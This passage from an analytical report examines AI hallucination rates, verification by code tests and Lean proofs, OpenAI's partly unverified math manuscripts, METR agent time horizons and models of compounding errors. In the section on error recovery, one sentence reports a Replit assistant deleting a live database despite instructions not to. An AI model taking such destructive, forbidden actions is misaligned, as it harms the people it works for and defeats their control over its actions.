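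For research questions, Fan and colleagues also published separate figures for the two tests. With search, Opus's faulty references fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The figures for unsupported content include nearly all the faulty references, because the checker doesn't credit a claim to a source it can't verify. Subtracting the first from the second gives a rough figure for claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

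| Model | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 45.2% |

Search nearly eliminated invented and garbled references for both models. It halved the share of misreported sources for Opus but left it almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2's citations usually led to real papers, but nearly half the time the paper did not fully support the claim. These errors are harder to notice than invented titles because finding them requires reading the paper.

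Fan and colleagues' explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, whereas Claude cited more encyclopedias, whose text it could presumably read. If that accounts for most of the difference, a tool that opens PDFs would fix much of the problem, and the engineering claim would hold for this kind of error. Fan and colleagues also consider this problem easier to fix than the other main one they found, obscure facts, which they call intrinsically difficult because new ones keep appearing.

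A smaller experiment used 350 short questions to test models on obscure facts. Models often abstained when asked about a paper or artwork that did not exist, but tended to guess about real ones that few people have heard of. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. The same tendency could cause errors in a model that decides when to search, since it might not look up a title that appeared only rarely in its training text.

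Larger models did better on HalluHard. Without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full-size GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus. On AA-Omniscience, size did not reliably predict the hallucination rate, but that rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. HalluHard counts failures among all the claims it checks, so a model with more knowledge can lower its rate by getting more claims right, which makes errors and capability hard to separate in this kind of test.

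More reasoning had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, although it rose between the low and medium settings. Opus's rate stayed at about 45% regardless of reasoning effort. Models made more unsupported claims later in a conversation, except in programming. One reason may be that they see their own earlier answers. In research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones.

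A 30% failure rate on HalluHard can include true statements, because a statement fails if the cited source doesn't contain it. The checker once rejected a reference because the page range was off by one page. It can also misjudge whether a source supports a claim, which takes judgement to decide even with the source open. Two postgraduates who independently labelled more than 120 claims agreed on this question 92.5% of the time. The checker agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

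### Running programs and checking proofs

Checking code takes less judgement, because a computer can run it. For example, a model may call read_jsonl from pandas, a data-analysis package that has no such function. The program then stops with an error at that line. Running the code would expose most of the inventions that HalluHard counts in programming. A model that ran its code before replying could fix them, so the rates in the table are probably higher than users of such a system would see.

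A program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so programmers write tests that compare its output with the right output for particular inputs. These tests can miss mistakes that occur only on other inputs, which is why Stroebl and colleagues' faulty program could pass.

A proof assistant avoids this limitation by checking an argument that covers every case at once. In Lean, the best-known one, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, however persuasive the argument may sound. The author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts provisionally and flags, so a proof without that word has no missing steps.

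Near-certain checking also makes repeated attempts more useful, because an imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers as successes. If the kernel accepts practically no invalid proofs, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can still be dependable, provided there is enough compute for that many attempts.

The kernel can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a company never makes a loss, and defines profit as revenue minus cost. If they declare revenue and cost as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a valid proof for any company, even one that loses money, because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0.

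Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the term "semantic review" for a human check that a formal statement captures the intended mathematics. This check is usually far less work than reading the proof, because the statement is much shorter. But the reviewer has to understand the definitions the statement uses, and a model may have written those too.

In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten formal proofs contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. For these results, human reviewers mainly had to assess the statements and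 their significance.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model it had tested on about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

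An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

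Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors could be considerably higher, since the figure includes only problems OpenAI found and acted on almost immediately. Lean normally catches a sign error that breaks an argument, because the next step no longer follows.

Results without a Lean version were much harder to check than to produce. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Experts typically need months or even years to review a major result, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In February, when its model attempted a smaller set of research problems, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review".

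Poor writing made the reviewers' job harder. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, but scientists have already found errors in them") recounts an essay in The Conversation in which a mathematician looked up the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. The essay's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another of the results, and its answer described the proof as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That answer doesn't establish that the proof is wrong, because it is only one model's assessment of another model's work, without a formal proof or an expert's report to support it.

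The premise holds up much better when an answer has a formal version. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formalising and verifying the solution took about a fifth as long as developing it, and most of that time may have been spent translating it into Lean. Mathematicians still have to examine the assumptions. According to Techno-Science, a formal proof also can't establish whether a result is new or whether the question was important.

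### What each kind of check can settle

Outside evidence settles some questions almost completely and others hardly at all. The following table puts common tasks in rough order, from the most conclusive check to the least:

| Task | Best available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Repeat it with a calculator | Whether it was the right sum to do |
| Proof written in Lean | Run the kernel | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |
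| Computer program | Run it on tests | Inputs that the tests leave out, and purposes they don't capture |
| Short recorded fact | Look it up | Whether the source is right |
| Claim about a paper or court ruling | Read the source in full | How closely the wording has to match |
| Long report | Check each claim separately | Important omissions, and whether the conclusion follows |
| Proof written in prose | Ask experts to read it | Mistakes that the experts miss |
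| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | Whether the stated probability was reasonable |
| Moral or artistic judgement | Compare people's opinions | Who is right when they disagree |

The effort these checks take doesn't follow the same order. A computer can do a calculation or run a small test in a moment, but translating a new proof into Lean can take hours. Looking up one fact is quick, but checking an answer with many claims takes many lookups.

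Fan and colleagues' two annotators took around ten hours to label just over 120 claims from ten answers, about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the cited papers first. Checking the same ten answers with their program cost about 11 cents for searches, plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini. In total, the program cost about a third as much as a general-purpose OpenAI model with web search and took about as long. An answer with 12 claims can still need up to 60 rounds of searching, which is a lot to do before every reply.

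The cost of checking matters even more in training, where a model produces huge numbers of answers and each needs a score. A company can run tests on millions of programs, but it can't pay experts to spend five minutes on each of millions of claims. Wei's verifier's law implies that models will improve fastest where checks are cheap and conclusive. If so, errors should fall fastest in arithmetic, programming and formal mathematics, and more slowly in long reports with citations, where many people would benefit most from fewer errors.

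A single forecast is hard to judge even after the event, since a dry day doesn't prove that a 70% chance of rain was a bad estimate. A developer needs many forecasts with known outcomes to test the model's calibration. Collecting them is practical for next-day weather, but much less so for whether a new drug will be on sale in ten years.

Judgements are even harder to check. If a model recommends that a city build a tram line, a checker can look up the construction costs and passenger numbers it cites. But the recommendation also depends on how much the city should value shorter journeys relative to lower taxes, which no source can establish.

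## Why small error rates matter in long tasks

The fifth premise of the engineering claim is that the errors left after abstaining and checking are few enough for real use. The acceptable error rate depends partly on the length of the task. For example, a biography of 20 claims will usually contain at least one error even if each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right.

This problem is more serious for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A wrong step early in a programming task can spoil everything built on it, while a false answer in a report may affect only one sentence.

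### Doing a task once and doing it every time

A model that succeeds on half of its attempts may always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, or it may have a 50% chance of solving each one. Users can learn which tasks to give the first kind of model, but they have to check every result from the second.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Better consistency would have helped only with the tasks the agent sometimes solved.

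*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites two analyses of METR's data that support the same conclusion. In one, all the runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The other measured the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, that length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. The two lengths would be equal if models always or never solved each task, so inconsistency matters, but many of the failures on these tasks occur because the model can't do the task.

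### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing the task rises to about 90%. On a task of 1,000 steps, the same agent's chance falls back to about 37%. The chance of success depends roughly on the expected number of uncorrected errors over the whole task, which is one in both 37% cases and a tenth in the 90% case.

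LeCun applied this arithmetic to tokens. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the answer can never return, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. Both assumptions strongly affect the result. For example, more tasks succeed when errors cluster in a few of them. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step, the average risk per step is still 1%, but about 57% of 100-step tasks succeed, compared with 37% when every task carries a 1% risk per step.

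The ability to recover from errors changes the result even more. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that has gone wrong has a 10% chance per step of noticing and fixing the problem. The chance that it is on track then levels off at about 91% instead of declining exponentially with the number of steps. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made the related point that writing out intermediate reasoning steps can make the final answer more likely to be right, even though it adds tokens.

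Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read about 60 transcripts from an older GPT-4 model and a later one. They found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often instead of repeating a failed action. Training in self-correction has also produced modest gains. But an agent can't reverse every action. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. LeCun's formula fits irreversible actions better than it fits a draft the model can still revise.

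### Ord's half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a skilled human would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then work like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

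In this model, the time horizon at success rate *p* is:

*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × ln *p* / ln 0.5

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have these shorter horizons:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 91 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 52 seconds |

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's results about as well as the two-parameter curve METR used. He inferred that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

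Success declined more slowly among the human professionals METR hired to attempt the tasks. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (0.5^8), but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier failures. Ord also noted that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same curve, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

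In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate falls during a task if the parameter *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

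Very high success rates are harder to reach if the failure rate falls over the course of a task, because for a given 50% horizon, more of the failures must occur on short tasks. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute, instead of tasks of up to 14 minutes.

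METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Zhao disputes what the falling failure rate shows about agents. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The overall success rate drops by 28% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by less than 9% between five-hour and six-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant for each kind of task, but it seems to fall overall because nearly all the successes at five hours come from easy tasks.

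Zhao tries to separate the two explanations using repeated runs and finds some signs that the failure rate rises as an agent works. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and it is less clear on METR's newer set of tasks. METR's curve therefore can't show whether agents recover from mistakes during a task. To find out, experiments would have to vary the length of the same task.

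### What METR has measured

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons doubled about every seven months, so the 80% horizon reached a given length roughly 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizon did.

Later models departed from that pattern for a while. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon range from about three hours to the four hours given in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026).

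| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours | at least 4 to 5 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Mythos then lengthened the 80% horizon at least sixfold, so the apparent stall in reliability in late 2025 was temporary. GPT-5, the best measured agent when METR added it to its chart in August 2025, completed tasks of a little over two hours half the time. Mythos, added in May 2026, completed somewhat longer tasks four times out of five.

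The first three rows come from METR's original set of tasks and the last from an enlarged set. When METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on the enlarged set, the estimates changed somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, so the Mythos ratio is approximate. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and faulty tasks could skew them. For example, if the scoring program wrongly rejects one correct solution in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

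The horizon lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though the doubling times changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The first three 80% horizons in the table fall in that range, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot. The increase from 27 minutes to several hours is better evidence of progress, because difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

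METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but agents remained weaker at judgement than at programming. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

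AI agents also seem less reliable in everyday work inside AI companies than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Naam uses these data and a similar chart from Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

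Part of the difference comes from which people are timed. METR measures how long skilled people new to the task take, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole difference, because extrapolating METR's trend to the latest models gives an 80% horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

### Karpathy's successive nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, argues that a convincing demonstration is only the first nine. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said in an interview quoted by Superagent (2025), a software company. The full interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, is subtitled with his remark that the problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult".

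If he is right, improving reliability takes a predictable amount of effort but produces less and less visible progress. The second nine raises the success rate by 9 percentage points, and the third by 0.9. The third would barely change the average scores on a leaderboard, even though it removes nine tenths of the remaining failures.

Ord's original model leads to a similar conclusion. Each further nine divides the time horizon by ten, which takes a little over three doublings to recover. With a doubling time of seven months, every nine therefore adds about two years. (Equal time isn't the same as equal work if developers spend more each year.)

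The analogy fits agents that act unattended in varied conditions and can do lasting harm when they fail. A car has one attempt at a junction. The rare situations it handles badly may have little in common, so engineers must find and fix many separate faults. Some of these agents need to be far more reliable than a chatbot. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

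When outputs are easy to check, an agent can become more reliable without any improvement in the model. A programming agent, for example, can make ten attempts at a function and run the tests on each before anyone uses the result. A check that catches nine tenths of the remaining errors cuts the error rate tenfold, provided the agent can repair or discard what fails. Another tenfold cut by the same method requires a second check that misses different errors, but models often miss the same ones.

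Human review can make a very unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person four hours, and the person can tell in half an hour whether it succeeded. Delegating the task takes an average of 2.5 hours of the person's time, because they always spend half an hour on the review and half the time spend another four hours redoing the work. If the review takes two hours, delegating saves no time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work from OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so quick review isn't always possible.

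### What average accuracy leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures of them for agents:

| Aspect | What the measures record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
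| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

For each task, the consistency of outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks on every run scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04.

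The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Its original version had 50 such tasks, but 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the remaining 26.

Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months, but this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Outcomes remained inconsistent, and small models were often at least as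 consistent as large ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions.

This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not improve every kind of reliability, but weaker evidence that errors are hard to reduce. The overall score falls when an agent solves the same task by different routes or at different cost, even if it is right every time. Most models also already scored close to the maximum on handling tool failures and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise.

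The consistency measure can also fall because a model has become more capable. An agent that never solves a task scores 1 on it, and the score drops to zero when the agent learns to solve it half the time. Agents that go from never solving a task to always solving it are inconsistent in between, so a model that keeps starting to solve harder tasks will always have some that it solves only sometimes. A better test of a delay would follow the same tasks over several generations of models and measure how long agents take to go from sometimes solving a task to always solving it.

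### A delay or a harder problem

On METR's software tasks, 80% reliability has lagged behind capability, recently by less than a year. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend, but it has not measured them. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about two years after the 50% horizon if the failure rate were constant, or about three and a half years after if *k* were 0.6.

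Results on GAIA give reason to doubt that a delay of this kind is automatic. If consistency on open-ended tasks barely improves in two years of rapid progress, developers may have to train for it directly, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. Existing measurements don't show that this would be harder than raising capability, because they don't record how much effort developers have put into consistency.

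The fifth premise therefore holds for many short tasks, and for longer ones where a person or program can easily catch the failures, but not yet for long, unattended work in which one uncorrected mistake has serious consequences. An agent that succeeds four times out of five on a three-hour task has only about a one-in-three chance of completing five such tasks in a row, if its failures are independent.

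## Whether errors have fallen as fast as capability has risen

METR's horizons compare reliability with capability on one kind of work. Comparing overall errors with overall capability is harder, partly because people who say errors are the easier problem can mean different things.

### Four meanings of "more tractable"

One meaning of "easier" is that errors are falling faster than capability is rising. Testing this would require results for both over the same months, on unchanged tests and in comparable units. A few tests have long series of results, but there is no common unit for comparing errors with capability.

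"Easier" could also mean that a given improvement costs less. Comparing costs would require knowing what companies spend on computation, data and staff to reduce errors and to increase capability. Even with full accounts, an auditor would have trouble separating the two, because one run of reinforcement learning can teach a model both to solve harder problems and to abstain on those it can't solve.

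A third meaning is that errors can fall while capability stays about the same, and this has happened on short factual questions. Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of such questions, fell by about two fifths from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. General capability barely changed between the same two models. Their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, rose by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

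Finally, "more tractable" can mean that the problem needs fewer new ideas. Testing this would require tracing each large improvement to its cause and checking whether researchers already knew the method. Web search, automatic tests and rewards for abstaining are all established methods. By contrast, much of the recent growth in capability came from a new approach, in which models reason at length before answering. Since September 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index have risen by 14 points a year, but by only 6 among models that don't reason this way. There is less evidence about errors, because companies often don't explain how they reduced them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for the model as a whole, but doesn't link its lower hallucination rate to any of them.

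### The capability record

Epoch's index estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several benchmarks, and fits one capability score to each model. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, the best score rises by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in about 16 months. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, which exceeds GPT-5's score by more than half that gap.

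Progress on the hardest mathematics was more abrupt. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached 88%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

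Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026, so faulty problems may explain some of the early failures, but they can't explain most of the progress. On the corrected set alone, failures fell from about 25% for GPT-5.5, released in April, to 2.4% for Astra.

### What developers report about errors

Developers also report large reductions in errors. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

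Both figures are relative, and OpenAI gives no starting point. A fall of 52.5% could mean that the share of claims that were false fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. The company also says the new model writes shorter answers. If the 52.5% refers to the number of false claims per answer, some of the fall could come from making fewer claims overall.

If OpenAI compared the newer model's answers with the ones people had flagged, the older model would look worse than it was. People flag answers because they are wrong, and a model that errs at random would often do better on a second try. Generating new answers from both models would avoid this bias.

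OpenAI published absolute hallucination rates for Astra (4.2%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (12.2%), from an internal benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that these rates had changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then back again. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test set-up. But a few points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%. Astra hallucinates about a third as often as Sol by the first pair of figures, and about a fifth as often by the second.

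Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's technical documentation says very little about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the questions resemble what people ask ChatGPT, or whether abstaining lowers the rate. A capability score also changed in the same two days, when the announcement gave Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 87.8%, 78% and 83%.

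### Why the scales don't line up

A capability score is also an error rate, subtracted from 100%. When the best FrontierMath score rose from 5% to 97.6%, failures fell from 95% to 2.4%. This suggests a rough common measure, the time it takes failures to halve:

halving time = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(first failure rate / last failure rate)

Applied to figures given so far, it produces these results:

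| Test and models | What counts as a failure | First rate | Last rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best model at each date | Any problem not solved | 95% (July 2025) | 2.4% (September 2026) | Under 3 months |
| GPQA, Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6 Astra | Any question not answered correctly | 40% (February 2024) | 4% (September 2026) | 9 months |
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | A wrong answer | 49% (August 2025) | 19% (September 2026) | 9 months |
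| AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Any question not answered correctly | 61% (August 2025) | 37% (September 2026) | 18 months |

Capability appears to have risen much faster than errors have fallen when measured by FrontierMath, but at about the same rate when measured by GPQA. Neither test measures capability as a whole. Astra still failed more than 40% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools.

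What counts as a failure matters as much as the choice of test. FrontierMath and GPQA give no credit for abstaining. If abstentions on AA-Omniscience also count as failures, OpenAI's progress was half as fast. Google's wrong answers halved about every four months between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, but the share of questions its models failed to answer correctly rose from 44% to 50%. A developer can reduce wrong answers by training a model to abstain more often, but that can't raise its FrontierMath score.

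Composite measures of capability also disagree. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that OpenAI quoted at launch, Astra barely improved on Sol, scoring 61.2 to Sol's 60.9. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead on the index's current version. Someone could cite the older version and OpenAI's hallucination benchmark to argue that errors fell faster than capability rose. They could also use FrontierMath to argue the opposite about the same two models, because failures there fell sevenfold while hallucinations fell about threefold.

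### Whether capability lowers errors by itself

Early evidence suggested that developers could not rely on greater capability alone to reduce errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. It classified their responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models with more training to follow instructions got more questions right, but they also avoided far fewer, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. People asked to check the responses often accepted the wrong ones.

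OpenAI met a similar result with its reasoning models. In April 2025, its system card for o3 and o4-mini gave results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Epoch index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 147.1 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 36% | 48% |

The card describes the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. If the rate is a share of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. That fits OpenAI's observation that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The smaller o4-mini had less knowledge to draw on. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the result.

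Models released since then show both effects, greater knowledge and readier guessing. The next table sets Epoch's index beside results on the first version of AA-Omniscience:

| Model | Released | Epoch index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 144.4 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
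| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 59% | 92% | 38% |

Within each company, wrong answers fell as capability rose, but only because the newer models answered more questions correctly. The hallucination rate rose by 11 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Sol, and by 16 points between Anthropic's Opus and Fable 5. If Fable 5 had kept the older Opus's rate, it would have been wrong on about 17% of questions instead of 22%. Across companies, capability is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. Sol and Fable 5 are too close on Epoch's index to rank with confidence, but Sol gave about 16 more wrong answers per hundred questions.

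These comparisons are approximate. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at release, nine points lower than the later figure in the table. Artificial Analysis replaced its grading model in between, which may explain the difference. Fable 5's safety filters also sent 9% of the questions to an older model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

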